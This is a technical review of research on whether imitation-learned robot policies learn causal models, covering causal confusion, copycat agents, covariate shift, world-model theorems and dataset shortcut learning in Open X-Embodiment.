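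A robot that has gripped one of the two bowls with 5 newtons could make the same mistake and predict that the bowl is light, because that force always went with a light bowl in the recordings. A policy that sees only the current image has no record of its past actions, but an image of its arm halfway to a bowl contains some of the same information. Ortega and colleagues expect the error to be small when observations reveal the hidden fact, such as when a camera clearly shows which object the task concerns.

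### Learning to experiment from recordings

Ortega and colleagues concluded that demonstrations alone are not enough in general to teach cause and effect, because the expert may know something that the recordings leave out. Lampinen and colleagues studied recordings in which the expert also starts without that knowledge and has to run experiments to get it.

Each episode in their first environment has five variables, A to E, connected by a new causal graph. The expert intervenes on each variable in turn, observes the changes, and then receives a goal, such as making E as large as possible. The expert uses these observations to choose the best intervention. The researchers trained a network on recordings of these episodes by behavioural cloning. In all the training graphs, D had no direct or indirect influence on E. In the test graphs, D was either the strongest influence on E or lay on the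 path from the strongest influence to E.

The network ran its own experiments in the test graphs, found the new connection and earned close to the best possible reward. Its choices were closer to the expert's than to those of four simpler rules, two of which relied on correlations. Follow-up tests showed that the network had to intervene itself; observing the variables was not enough. In a harder version with ten variables, a cue marked the five that mattered, and the network learned to experiment on only those five, even in combinations that had never appeared in training.

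This does not contradict Ortega and colleagues. The expert's later choices depended on the results of her experiments, and the recordings included those results, so the learner had the same information she did. According to Zhang and colleagues, this is the simplest case in which cloning works.

Another experiment by Lampinen and colleagues bears more directly on colour. A simulated agent has to pick the odd one out among objects that differ in colour, shape and texture. In the training data, the right object was always unique in all three features, so the features were completely confounded and neither the actions nor the rewards showed which one mattered. The researchers also trained the agent to predict a written explanation of each result, which supplied the missing information. When the three features later pointed to different objects, agents trained on explanations about shape chose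 the object with the unique shape, and agents trained on explanations about texture chose the one with the unique texture.

The 70-billion-parameter language model Chinchilla succeeded at a text version of the odd-one-out task after reading four worked examples. It could apply the procedure to a feature that had never been the right one in the examples, but only if the examples included explanations or reasoning.

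These results show that a passively trained system can learn a strategy for finding out what causes what, but not that it can learn one from ordinary robot data. The environments had few variables and few possible actions, and the recordings contained many experiments. A person collecting grasping data usually just picks up the bowl. She could instead raise it slightly, watch for a slip and tighten the grip if needed. A policy with the slip in its observation history would then have the same evidence about the weight as she did.

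### What robustness would require

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, work out what an agent must have learned if it performs well under many distribution shifts. The agent makes one decision, and its score depends on that decision and the state of the environment. A shift is an intervention on some part of the environment, such as moving an object, or a random mixture of such interventions. The agent is told which shift has occurred. Its regret, $\delta$, is the difference between the best achievable expected score and its own.

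They prove that if the regret stays below a small $\delta$ under all mixtures of such shifts, on any of the environment's variables, then anyone who knows the scoring rule and can query the agent's decisions can reconstruct an approximate causal model of everything that influences the score. The error in the model's probabilities is zero when $\delta=0$ and grows in proportion to $\delta$ while $\delta$ is small, though weak causal links may go undetected. The result holds for almost all environments where the best decision depends on how likely the various states of the environment are and the decision does not change the variables that determine the score.

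The proof looks for the point at which the agent changes its mind. Suppose a robot must choose a firm or a gentle grip without seeing whether a bowl is wet. Firm is right for a wet bowl and gentle for a dry one, and the right grip scores 1 and the wrong one 0. Turning on the tap makes the bowl wet with a probability $p$ that only the robot knows. An experimenter tells the robot that she will turn on the tap with probability $q$ and otherwise dry the bowl. The firm grip then has an expected score of $pq$ and the gentle grip $1-pq$. An optimal robot switches from gentle to firm at

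$$q=\frac{1}{2p}$$

If the robot switches at $q=0.625$, then $p=0.8$. A robot with regret of up to 0.05 might switch anywhere between about 0.594 and 0.656, which puts the estimate of $p$ between 0.76 and 0.84. Repeating the procedure with the tap off shows whether the tap makes a difference, and testing other variables in a similar way reveals the rest of the graph.

The theorem assumes that an agent's actions do not affect the things that determine its score, so it does not cover most robot control, where actions move those objects. Richens and Everitt say the assumption mainly simplifies the proofs, and they expect to be able to drop it.

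Even an extended theorem could not show whether a policy that fails on a red bowl has a causal model, because the theorem applies only to policies that are robust to every shift. The policy may have no causal model of grasping, or it may have a good one and misjudge where the red rim is. Passing the colour test would not be enough for the theorem to apply, since the policy would also have to cope with changes in weight, friction and everything else.

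The result partly supports the critics. An agent without an approximately correct causal model must do badly under some shift, although the theorem does not identify which one. Richens and Everitt add that if the training data cannot identify the causal model, no training method can guarantee this kind of robustness from those data. This limits what cloning can learn from confounded recordings like those of the two bowls.

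They also prove the converse, that an accurate causal model is enough to work out good decisions under any such shift. This proof concerns what someone could calculate from the model if told what has changed, so a robot's failure doesn't show that it lacks the model. The robot may have the model without using it, or may not know that anything has changed.

### World models in agents with many goals

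Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider agents whose actions do change the environment, and they vary the agent's goals instead of its surroundings. A world model in their sense is an estimate of the probability $p$ that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. The agent sees the full state and receives goals made up of as many as $n$ steps. Its chance of achieving each goal is at least $1-\delta$ times that of the best possible agent. Its policy then determines an estimate of each such probability with an error of at most

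$$\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

If an outcome has a probability of 0.8 and $\delta=0.1$, the error is at most about 0.08 for goals of 51 steps and under 0.03 for goals of 501 steps.

One can extract the agent's estimate by offering it a choice of two goals. Suppose a grasp works 80% of the time, and the agent can try for either more than $r$ successes in ten grasps or at most $r$. Its first action shows which goal it has chosen. The better choice is "more than 7" when $r$ is 7, with a 68% chance of success, and "at most 8" when $r$ is 8, with a 62% chance. The value of $r$ at which the agent switches goals shows roughly how likely it thinks the grasp is to work.

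In tests on a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, the method recovered fairly accurate models even from agents that failed some goals completely. However, Richens and colleagues prove that an agent that pursues only immediate results can be optimal without its policy revealing anything about the environment's transition probabilities.

The paper presents the theorem as an answer to Brooks, who argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behaviour does not need an internal one. A follower of Brooks could object that the extraction procedure builds the model and the agent merely reacts. Richens and colleagues partly concede this. They claim only that the policy contains the information, and make no claim that the agent plans with it or about what the agent knows.

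Critics such as John Wentworth raised a similar objection to the "good regulator theorem" of 1970, which people often cite as proof that every good controller contains a model of what it controls. They pointed out that the "model" could be a policy that does the same thing in every state. Richens and colleagues accept this criticism but reply that their own theorem recovers probabilities that predict how the real environment will behave. The dispute is partly about what "world model" means. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that the term remains ambiguous and that one can view even an action policy as implicitly containing a world model.

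The 2025 proof assumes that the agent sees everything and always acts the same way in the same situation, which rules out most robots with cameras and all diffusion policies that sample their actions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to both cases, though the model that can be extracted from an agent that samples its actions is less accurate. Neither theorem shows that existing VLA models contain a world model. Success on a few dozen instructions is much weaker than near-optimal performance on the long either-or goals in the proof. Researchers have to examine a particular network's internal activity to find out what it represents.

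A robot that did meet the condition might still fail on a red bowl. Richens and colleagues show that coping with new goals takes strictly less causal knowledge than coping with new environments. If two features of a state always change together, as with the lamp and the gripper, an agent can predict and plan perfectly without knowing which causes the other. It needs to know once someone intervenes on one of them. Repainting a bowl is an intervention that changes the environment but not the goal.

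## Policies that mistake a correlate for a cause

A policy's own actions change what it observes next, so a correlation in the demonstrations can break even when no one changes an object's appearance. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the standard account of how this misleads cloned policies.

### The brake light

In an example from de Haan and colleagues, two networks learn to drive from the same recordings. Network A receives an image of the windscreen and the dashboard, and network B receives the same image with the dashboard covered. Both reach a low training loss, but only B drives well. The dashboard has a light that comes on when the driver brakes, and A brakes only when that light is on, so it treats an effect of braking as the cause. De Haan and colleagues say the telltale symptom of this error is that more information makes the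 policy worse.

Their causal graph shows where the correlation comes from. The observation at time $t$ consists of features $X^t_1,\dots,X^t_n$, such as the pedestrian and the light, and only some of them cause the expert's action $A^t$. All of them depend on the previous moment, $Z^t=[X^{t-1},A^{t-1}]$. A pedestrian in the road a moment ago made the driver brake, which turned on the light. The pedestrian is still there, so the driver keeps braking. $Z^t$ therefore confounds the light and the braking. This correlation comes from how cars work rather than from how people collected the data, so recordings of another driver in another city would contain it too.

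A policy can predict a driver's actions more accurately than another policy and still drive worse. Suppose that in 1,000 recorded moments, a driver stops for pedestrians ten times and brakes for 20 moments each time. The brake light shows whether she was braking one moment earlier, so it differs from her current action at only 20 moments, the start and end of each stop. The rule "brake when the light is on" is therefore right 98% of the time. If the network misreads whether there is a pedestrian at a random 3% of moments, a policy that brakes for pedestrians is right 97% of the time. It scores lower than the light rule on these recordings and on any held-out recordings of the same kind. On the road, however, the light is off when the trip starts, so the policy that follows it never brakes.

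Network A receives both cues, but combining them does not help. When the light is off and the reading shows a pedestrian, the reading is wrong at about 24 moments and marks the real start of a stop at about ten, so driving on gives a lower training loss. The most accurate policy brakes only when the light is on and the reading shows a pedestrian. This policy is right 98.4% of the time, but it never starts to brake.

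### Tests with the previous action added

De Haan and colleagues tested for the effect in five simulated tasks: MountainCar, in which a car must rock its way out of a valley; Hopper, which uses a one-legged robot; and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. The experts were policies trained by reinforcement learning. In one version of each task, the cloned policy's input included the expert's previous action, as an extra number or, in the games, as a digit on the screen. In the other version, random noise replaced the number, and the game screens had no digit. The networks and demonstrations were otherwise the same.

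The policies predicted held-out expert actions almost perfectly whether or not they were given the previous action. Without it, their rewards approached the expert's as the number of demonstrations grew, but policies given the previous action needed many more demonstrations to do as well, or never did. In Pong, the policy shown the digit had a lower loss on held-out demonstrations than the policy without it, but scored worse in the game.

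As a more realistic example, the paper reproduces results from Dequan Wang and colleagues, who had trained driving policies in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. Some of these policies also received the car's recent path. Perplexity measures how badly a policy predicts held-out driving, so lower is better.

| Input | Perplexity | Distance | Interventions | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With history | 0.834 | 144.92 | 2.94 | 6.49 |
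| Without history | 0.989 | 268.95 | 1.30 | 3.38 |

De Haan and colleagues call this strong evidence that causal misidentification is common in realistic settings. The pattern is consistent with that claim, but the collision counts varied a lot (±5.72 with history and ±2.55 without). The figures also do not show which part of the input the policy with history relied on. The Atari and MountainCar tests are better evidence on that point because the two versions differed only in the previous action.

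### Searching for the right inputs

If a policy fails because it uses the wrong features, one remedy is to find the right ones. With $n$ features, each of which either is or is not a cause of the expert's action, there are $2^n$ possible subsets. De Haan and colleagues first train a single network to act on any of them. For each training example, the computer picks a random subset, sets the other features to zero, and tells the network which ones it kept:

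$$\pi_G(X)=f_\phi([X\odot G,\;G])$$

$G$ is a list of $n$ ones and zeros, $\odot$ multiplies each feature by the matching entry of $G$, and $\phi$ stands for the network's parameters. Changing $G$ turns the trained network into a policy that brakes for pedestrians, one that brakes for the light, or one that uses any other combination of features. Training uses only the demonstrations, so it can't determine which of these policies is right.

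The second step chooses among them by trial runs or by questions to the expert. In a trial run, the computer picks a subset, lets the corresponding policy act for one episode and records the total reward. A linear regression on all the runs so far gives each feature a weight $w_i$, which is high if runs that used the feature went well. The computer then picks the next subset with probability

$$P(G)\propto\exp\Big(\sum_i w_iG_i\Big)$$

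and, after a set number of runs, keeps the most probable one. With 30 features there are more than a billion subsets but only 30 weights to estimate. The price is an assumption that the features contribute to the reward separately.

When an expert is available, the method runs policies for many different subsets and finds the situations where their actions differ most, such as an empty road with the brake light on. The expert says what she would do in those situations, and the method favours the subsets whose policies match her answers.

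On MountainCar and Hopper, the method identified the true causes, and tens of trial runs brought its rewards close to those of policies that had never received the previous action. Asking the expert questions closed only part of the gap, but it required far fewer answers than DAgger, the usual method of this kind, in which the learner acts and the expert labels the situations it encounters. DAgger needed hundreds of answers on MountainCar and tens of thousands on Hopper to reach similar rewards.

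The Atari games required an extra step because individual pixels are not meaningful features. A second network compressed each frame into 30 or 50 numbers, with a training objective that encouraged each number to describe a separate aspect of the picture. The compression itself lowered the scores. Trial runs recovered all of the remaining loss in Pong and UpNDown and some of it in Enduro, while querying the expert did not work in any of the games. In Pong, the researchers randomised the numbers that the method had rejected and turned the result back into a picture. The digit changed, but the ball and paddles stayed where they were.

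The method depends on this separation of features. When the researchers deliberately mixed the features on MountainCar, so that each input contained a bit of every feature, the reward fell from −137 to −145 with trial runs and from −140 to −165 with questions to an expert. The method also chooses one subset of features for the whole task, which would not suit Lee's block-stacking robot, because the features relevant to that robot depended on the situation.

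Both ways of choosing a subset go beyond behavioural cloning, since one needs practice and a reward and the other needs an expert available to consult. The paper explains why recordings alone were not enough. A common statistical test counts a feature as a cause if it still carries information about the expert's action once the previous state and action are known. On MountainCar, this test would have rejected both true causes along with the nuisance factor, because the past almost completely determined the present. The true causes carried only 0.013 and 0.019 bits of this information, and the nuisance factor carried 0.027.

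### The copycat problem

Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, studied the same error in policies that receive several recent observations but no explicit record of past actions. Such a policy can still infer the previous action from the last two frames. In their example, a driver waiting at a red light brakes until it turns green and then accelerates. A policy that repeats the previous action matches the driver at every moment but one, yet it would never set off if it were controlling the car. Wen and colleagues expect the problem wherever an expert's actions change slowly and past actions can be inferred from the observations.

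Researchers cloned experts in six simulated robot tasks, using joint positions from the last two time steps. They then trained a small network to predict each action from the previous nine. The clones' actions were easier to predict than the experts' in all six tasks. For the humanoid, the prediction error was 0.018 for the clone and 0.693 for the expert. A two-legged walker kept repeating the same knee movement until it fell, and some HalfCheetah clones never moved. Across the tasks, the clones with the most predictable actions tended to earn the smallest share of the expert's reward.

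However, in five of the six tasks, policies with two observations did better on average than policies with one. A single set of joint positions does not show how fast the robot is moving, so the second observation helped despite the copying. On HalfCheetah, the reward was −38 with one observation and 820 with two, still well below the expert's 1,336.

One remedy makes the previous action harder to recover from the policy's internal features. A second network is trained to predict the previous action from those features, and the policy is trained to make that prediction fail. Removing all information about the previous action would harm the policy, because the next action is usually similar. The second network therefore also receives the correct next action, which lets the policy keep the information the two actions share. On Hopper, this method raised the reward from 293 to 683, although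 the policy's error in predicting the expert's actions on held-out data became about ten times as large. Adding a penalty on the amount of information in the features raised the reward to 1,086, compared with the expert's 1,780.

Wen and colleagues also tried the subset search, which did no better than plain cloning with two observations in the four tasks where they could run it. They attribute this to the search's need for separated features. Their own method did not significantly improve results with image inputs, and they left that case unresolved.

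### The covariate-shift diagnosis

In *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) agree that policies rely too heavily on their own previous actions, but argue that the problem is covariate shift, not causation. Covariate shift means that a policy receives different inputs in use than in training. If a car brakes by mistake, its next input includes the fact that it just braked, so it brakes again and moves further from anything the expert did.

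Small errors can add up quickly in this way. If a policy errs in a fraction $\epsilon$ of the situations the expert encounters and the task lasts $T$ steps, it can make as many as $T^2\epsilon$ errors, whereas a method like DAgger can keep the total near $T\epsilon$. For a 100-step task and an error rate of 0.1%, these totals are up to 10 wrong actions and about 0.1, respectively.

Their objection to the causal account is that $Z^t$, the supposed confounder, is not hidden. In the 2019 tests, the policy received all the relevant variables, so the expert's response to a state that someone had set from outside would be the same as her response to that state in the recordings:

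$$P(a_t\mid do(s_t))=P(a_t\mid s_t)$$

Cloning would find the expert's rule if it had unlimited data covering every situation and a network able to represent that rule. This is close to the simplest case in Zhang and colleagues' analysis. Spencer and colleagues attribute cloning's failures to limited data or a network that cannot represent the rule.

They divide tasks into three regimes. In the easy regime, the network can reproduce the expert exactly, and more data is enough. In the hard regime, it cannot, and the policy reaches some situations the expert never visits, so it needs further help from the expert. In the middle regime, which they call "Goldilocks", the network is imperfect but the expert occasionally visits every situation the policy will reach. A simulator can then show where the policy spends its time, and training can give more weight to the matching recordings. If a situation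 makes up 1% of the recordings but 10% of the policy's own runs, each recording of it gets ten times the weight.

Experiments by Spencer and colleagues suggest that the effect is smaller than earlier work reported. With 25 demonstrations, plain cloning came close to the expert on most standard control tasks, even when the input included the previous action. On MountainCar, the expert scored −99.6, plain cloning −107.8, and cloning with the previous action −105.4. Adding the previous action lowered the average score on two walking tasks, from 5,349 to 4,451 and from 3,353 to 2,920, but these differences were smaller than the variation in scores. Spencer and colleagues say they also repeated some experiments in which others, including de Haan and colleagues, had found that cloning performed poorly, and got reasonable results with better optimisation and different networks.

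They concede that if a confounder really is unobserved, de Haan and colleagues are right that cloning will do badly even with unlimited data.

### What would tell the two apart

Both sides agree that the policy relies on the brake light and that the mistake shows up when the policy drives. They disagree about why training doesn't correct it, and the answer depends on what counts as observed. In the invented drive, the camera image contains the pedestrian, but the network misreads it 3% of the time. When the light is off and the reading shows a pedestrian, the driver brakes in 29% of cases. If the light were disconnected, and so always off, she would brake in 89% of the cases where the reading shows a pedestrian. The pedestrian is therefore a confounder partly hidden from the network. With perfect vision, the two percentages would be equal, and Spencer and colleagues' equation would hold.

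One test is to add data and improve the network's vision. If the gap between policies with and without the extra input closes, the cause was limited data or a limited network. If the gap remains, the input is missing something the expert responded to. The 2019 results were mixed, since some policies caught up after many more demonstrations and others did not within the range tested.

A different test shows what a particular policy relies on. An experimenter can take an ordinary moment from the recordings and turn only the brake light on or off. If the policy's action changes, it is using the light. She can also place the car where the expert never drove, such as halfway off the road, with the light working normally. A policy that fails only in such places has a gap in its training data and need not have mistaken a correlate for a cause.

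Both faults would produce a low loss on held-out demonstrations and poor performance in use. This is a problem for the fifth premise of the argument against learned controllers, that failure shows a policy lacks a causal model. Comparing policies with and without the suspect input is more informative, because both face the same risk of drifting off course. Such comparisons support the third premise, that policies come to rely on nuisance factors, at least where researchers added the factor themselves.

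### Policies with histories in 2025 and 2026

Most leading robot policies avoid the copycat problem by acting on the current observation or a very short history. As a result, they cannot remember earlier events, such as which drawers they have already searched. Researchers who want robots with memory have had to return to the problem, now with diffusion policies.

Torne, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction*, repeated a version of the predictability test on three simulated tasks. Policies trained by ordinary regression still copied, in that their actions were easier to predict from the previous one than the expert's were. Diffusion policies had the opposite fault. The link between their successive actions was roughly 10 to 100 times weaker than in the demonstrations, though some of that may come from the randomness with which they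 choose actions. Across six tasks, receiving a history clearly reduced the success of diffusion policies but not of regression policies, so copying the last action is unlikely to explain the drop. Diffusion policies succeeded more often when they were trained to reconstruct their past actions as well as predict future ones, which is almost the reverse of the 2020 remedy.

*BPP* (Mark, Liang et al., 2026) found that plain history still did not help on average on real robots. Across four two-armed tasks that require memory, policies with history succeeded in 12.8% of trials and policies without it in 14.4%. History helped in two tasks and hurt in the other two. In one task, the robot had to put exactly two handfuls of marshmallows into a bowl. A policy with history sometimes made the dropping motion with an empty gripper, as if replaying a demonstration.

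Mark and colleagues attribute this to poor coverage of possible histories, whose number grows exponentially with their length. Demonstrations by skilled operators contain few of the histories that a clumsy robot produces. In a simulation where a robot had to enter a seven-digit password, the researchers trained the policy to output the number of buttons it had pressed. Its counts became more accurate on unseen demonstrations, but on its own runs their accuracy fell from 86% to 18%, and the success rate fell from 56% to 19%. The 2019 pattern recurred even though the added information was exactly what the task required.

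Predicting 50 actions at a time instead of ten reduced the problem, perhaps because repeating the last action predicts the next action well but the next 50 poorly. Replacing the full history with a few key moments chosen by a vision-language model, such as a drawer opening, also reduced it, raising average success on the real robots to 53.6%. But on the one task where the researchers varied the amount of data, a policy given the full history did as well as this method once it had enough demonstrations, as one would expect from Spencer and colleagues' diagnosis.

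Agarwal, Wei and colleagues trained close to 200 diffusion policies for *Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths* (2026) and concluded that long histories are less harmful than earlier work had suggested. With a suitable network, long histories did no harm in a simple lifting task, even with 25 demonstrations. In two harder tasks they reduced success when data were scarce, but this effect shrank as data increased. A version of the marshmallow task also worked on a real robot with 100 demonstrations and a plain history of 92 observations, though the robot and set-up differed from those of Mark and colleagues.

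When data was scarce, policies with longer histories again had a lower loss on held-out demonstrations but also a lower success rate, this time in a task that required fitting a square nut onto a peg. Agarwal and colleagues read this as a sign of covariate shift, but they warn that the result comes from a single training run. In another task, the robot had to push a block to the centre and then back to where it started. Policies trained with long histories on little data often failed at the pushing itself. When they completed both pushes, they usually returned the block to the correct side, so they had used the history to determine where it started. These results don't show which features the failing policies relied on, and Agarwal and colleagues say that causal confusion in diffusion policies has yet to be rigorously tested.

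## Shortcuts that come from how robot data is collected

Some correlations exist only because of who recorded the data, unlike the one between braking and the brake light, which appears no matter who records the driving. For example, one laboratory might film its arm from the left, in front of a white wall, and teach it to stack cups, while another films from the right, over a wooden table, and teaches its arm to open drawers. Within each set of recordings the background never changes, so it cannot correlate with anything. Pooling the two sets makes the background predict the task, so a policy can choose between cups and drawers without using the instruction.

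*Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (Xing, Luo and colleagues, 2025) looks for this problem in Open X-Embodiment, the largest open collection of robot data. The collection has more than a million recorded episodes, combined from data sets that separate groups collected with different robots in different rooms. Several well-known policies were trained on it, including OpenVLA and Physical Intelligence's π0.

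In one test, Xing and colleagues used SIMPLER, a simulator that reproduces the settings of two of the collection's data sets, Bridge and RT-1. They instructed three policies trained on the collection to "put the spoon on the towel", a task from Bridge. All three consistently went to pick up a Coke can, a task found only in RT-1. The training data included the spoon task, so a missing demonstration does not explain the failure. The researchers conclude that the policies relied on the look of the scene more than on the instruction, but they do not identify which visual feature triggered the wrong task.

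### Little variety within data sets, large gaps between them

To measure visual variety, Xing and colleagues took the first camera image of each episode and used two pretrained vision networks to turn it into a list of numbers, scaled to length one. The similarity of two images is $e^{-t\lVert x-y\rVert^2}$, where $x$ and $y$ are their lists and $t$ sets how quickly similarity fades with distance. With $t=20$, the setting for the main comparison, images at a distance of 0.1 have a similarity of 0.82, and images at a distance of 0.5 have less than 0.01. The diversity of a data set is the inverse of the average similarity within it:

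$$S_{\text{diversity}}=\frac{1}{\mathbb{E}\left[e^{-t\lVert x-y\rVert^2}\right]}$$

Disparity between data sets is the same quantity, computed over pairs of images from different data sets. A collection is fragmented when disparity is high relative to diversity.

All 27 data sets examined from Open X-Embodiment had much less visual diversity than standard collections of web images. Even DROID, a newer robot data set that its makers designed for variety, fell short by several orders of magnitude. The robot data sets were further apart from one another than the web collections were when only close matches counted, but closer together when looser resemblance counted. Almost every scene shows an arm at an indoor table, but hardly any image from one laboratory closely matches an image from another.

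The tasks also overlap little. Of the 182,158 tasks in the collection, only 165 appear in more than one data set, and only 3.7% of pairs of data sets share any task. These counts seem to be based on the wording of the instructions, so they may understate how much the tasks actually overlap.

Xing and colleagues also argue that a shortage of data cannot be the explanation, because vision-language models generalise well after training on fewer than a million images. That comparison is doubtful, because the paper's own list of data sets for training such models includes one with 400 million captioned images.

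### How much the camera reveals about the task

The paper derives a formula for the correlation in a pool of two equally large data sets. Let $u$ be a relevant factor, such as the task, and $v$ an irrelevant one, such as the camera's viewpoint. The measure is their normalised mutual information:

$$\bar I(u,v)=\frac{2\,I(u,v)}{H(u)+H(v)}$$

$H(u)$, the entropy of $u$, is the average number of bits needed to identify the task. If all tasks are equally common, this is one bit for two tasks, two bits for four tasks and four bits for sixteen. $I(u,v)$ is the number of those bits that knowing the viewpoint provides. The ratio is 0 if the viewpoint reveals nothing about the task and 1 if each determines the other.

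Suppose that the two data sets share no tasks and no viewpoints, and that tasks and viewpoints are independent within each. Identifying a task then takes one bit to say which data set it belongs to, plus the bits needed to find it within that data set. The same goes for viewpoints:

$$H(u)=1+\tfrac12\big[H(u_1)+H(u_2)\big],\qquad H(v)=1+\tfrac12\big[H(v_1)+H(v_2)\big]$$

The viewpoint gives away the data set, which is worth one bit. It supplies nothing more, because within a data set it is independent of the task, so $I(u,v)=1$. If $C$ is the sum of the four entropies within the data sets, then

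$$\bar I(u,v)=\frac{2}{2+C/2}=\frac{4}{C+4}$$

| In each data set | $C$ (bits) | $\bar I$ | Tasks still possible once the viewpoint is known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 task, 1 viewpoint | 0 | 1 | 1 of 2 |
| 4 tasks, 4 viewpoints | 8 | 0.33 | 4 of 8 |
| 16 tasks, 16 viewpoints | 16 | 0.2 | 16 of 32 |

The viewpoint supplies exactly one bit in every row. The ratio falls because the policy needs more information beyond that bit, so it must also use the instruction.

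It can also fall while the shortcut remains just as reliable. With one task and sixteen viewpoints in each data set, $C$ is again 8 and the ratio is again 0.33, but any viewpoint still identifies the task with certainty. Adding tasks at each laboratory should therefore help more than adding camera positions, but the formula doesn't show this difference because it sums the four entropies.

By the same reasoning, the problem is worse with more than two laboratories. Among 27 equally large data sets with nothing in common, the viewpoint supplies $\log_2 27$, or about 4.75, bits of information. If each data set has four tasks and four viewpoints, the ratio rises from 0.33 for two laboratories to 0.70. This fits Xing and colleagues' warning that adding data fragmented in the same way can harm generalisation.

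For data sets that overlap, they give an upper bound:

$$\bar I(u,v)\le 1-\frac{C}{C+(4-K)}$$

$K$ measures the overlap between the two data sets. For each factor in each data set, it adds the share of recordings whose value for that factor also occurs in the other data set, so it ranges from 0 to 4. The bound equals the first formula when $K = 0$ and is zero when $K = 4$.

This bound can fail, because the proof in effect assumes that both laboratories use the shared values equally often. Suppose two laboratories have the same two cameras and the same two tasks. The first uses the left camera in 90% of its recordings and, independently, does the spoon task in 90%. The second does each in 10%, also independently. Both laboratories use both cameras and do both tasks, so $K=4$ and the bound is zero. In the pooled data, however, guessing the spoon task from the left camera and the other task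 from the right camera is correct 82% of the time, and the true ratio is 0.32. To avoid this shortcut, laboratories that share tasks and viewpoints also have to agree on how often to use each.

### Why the picture beats the instruction

In the fragmented case, the instruction predicts the action at least as well as the viewpoint does, so the viewpoint's correlation with the action does not by itself explain why a policy would ignore the instruction. Xing and colleagues suspect that the size of the differences matters. Images differ much more between laboratories than instructions do, since most instructions describe picking up, placing, opening or closing something.

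They support this explanation with a linear model trained by gradient descent from zero weights. At the start, each weight grows in proportion to how strongly its input varies together with the action, so an input with larger differences gets a larger weight sooner. For example, if two data sets have correct actions $+1$ and $-1$, with the instruction coded as $\pm1$ and the background as $\pm3$, training ends with a weight of 0.1 on the instruction and 0.3 on the background. The background then contributes 0.9 of the output and the instruction 0.1. Combining the first instruction with the second background gives an output of $0.1-0.9=-0.8$, close to the action for the wrong task. Real policies are not linear, so the example makes the explanation plausible but does not confirm it.

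### Where real data depart from the formula

The derivation assumes that task and background are independent within each data set. Xing and colleagues call this approximately valid, but two of their examples from Open X-Embodiment violate it. In a Berkeley data set, the background changed as people moved about the laboratory, and the tasks changed over the same period. A Carnegie Mellon data set consists of separate scenes, each with its own tasks. Such a data set behaves like several smaller ones, so the correlation is stronger than the formula implies. In a third data set, Language Table, only the lighting changed occasionally, independently of the task, and this did no harm.

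Real mixtures are also unequal, because developers leave out some data sets and give others extra weight. Xing and colleagues measured how varied the images and written instructions were, but could not precisely measure the variety of object positions or grasps, so they do not give a value of $C$ for the actual collection.

A deeper difficulty is that viewpoint and background are partly relevant. A policy that sees only an image must account for the camera's angle to work out where to send the hand. The laboratories also use different robots, which need different commands for the same motion. A policy therefore benefits from recognising which laboratory it is in, but it goes wrong when it also infers the task from the laboratory.

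### Swapping the viewpoints

To test the theory, Xing and colleagues built pairs of data sets from LIBERO-Spatial, whose ten tasks differ in where the bowl starts. They removed the second bowl from the scene so that the policy could not confuse the two. Each data set in a pair had its own group of bowl positions and its own range of camera angles. The tests combined the positions from one data set with the camera angles from the other. Human raters gave each run a shortcut score: 1 if the arm clearly did the task that went with the viewpoint in the training data, 0.5 if it aimed between the two or hesitated, and 0 if it attempted the right task, even if it failed.

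The researchers trained two policies from scratch: a diffusion policy that receives no instructions and MiniVLA, a small VLA model. They also fine-tuned π0, which had already been trained on large-scale robot data. In the most fragmented settings, all three relied entirely on the viewpoint and never succeeded in the swapped tests. Each policy had some successes when the ranges of angles were widened or moved closer together. Adding bowl positions, with their instructions, helped both VLA models but did not reduce the diffusion policy's reliance on the viewpoint. The researchers attribute this to its lack of language input. The shortcut scores fell before the success rates rose, so a policy can stop relying on the viewpoint and still fail at the task.

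These experiments show the direction of the effect better than its size, because the researchers chose camera angles around the point where behaviour changed. They also kept the centre of each range fixed when they widened it, which brought the two ranges closer together. The test therefore does not separate the effect of variety within data sets from that of distance between them.

More variety was harmful in one case. The researchers raised the number of viewpoints from two to ten by giving each task its own, so the viewpoint identified the exact task as well as the data set. MiniVLA's success in the swapped tests dropped to zero.

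They then repeated the test with a real arm and two cameras. A tissue bag and a snack bag both lay on the table. The left camera filmed 20 demonstrations with the instruction to put the tissue bag on a plate, and the right camera filmed 20 with the instruction to put the snack bag on a plate. After fine-tuning π0 on these demonstrations, they tested it on each instruction using the other camera.

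| Fine-tuning data for π0 | Shortcut score | Success with cameras swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Two bags, one camera each | 0.6 | 20% |
| The same, plus a third object filmed by both cameras | 0 | 75% |
| The same two bags, plus synthetic images from the other camera | 0.15 | 55% |

After the third object was added, training favoured the right rule even though the data did not prove it, and the resulting policy showed no sign of the shortcut. Camera and instruction still matched perfectly for the two bags, so a policy could have fit the recordings by using the instruction for the third object and the camera for the bags. By the formula, if the third object makes up half of each data set, the ratio falls only from 1 to 0.4.

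Each condition had only ten trials. The experiment also lacked a comparison with an equal number of extra recordings that did not link the cameras, so some of the increase in success rate may come from the additional training data. More data alone would not readily explain why the shortcut score fell to zero.

### Breaking the correlation by editing images

The synthetic images in the last row came from ZeroNVS, a network that generates views of a scene from new angles. Xing and colleagues used it to show every recorded image from the other camera's position. They knew which correlation they wanted to break, whereas later research uses edited images as a general remedy for sensitivity to appearance.

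They also tried swapping objects, using software that cut the target object out of each image, filled in the background, pasted a different object in its place and put the original back elsewhere as a distractor. For the real-robot test, the training data showed a banana on a yellow tablecloth from the left and a watermelon without a tablecloth from the right. Only one of them was on the table at a time, so a policy could reproduce every demonstration by grasping whatever was there. In testing, both were present and the instruction named the one that the demonstrations had not shown in that scene.

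Adding the edited images lowered π0's shortcut score from 0.8 to about 0.25. In SIMPLER, using the Bridge and RT-1 settings, the score fell from 1.0 to about 0.68, so the policy still did the wrong task most of the time. The researchers did not compare success rates in this experiment because their editing was too crude for precise manipulation. They have not tried either form of editing on all of Open X-Embodiment.

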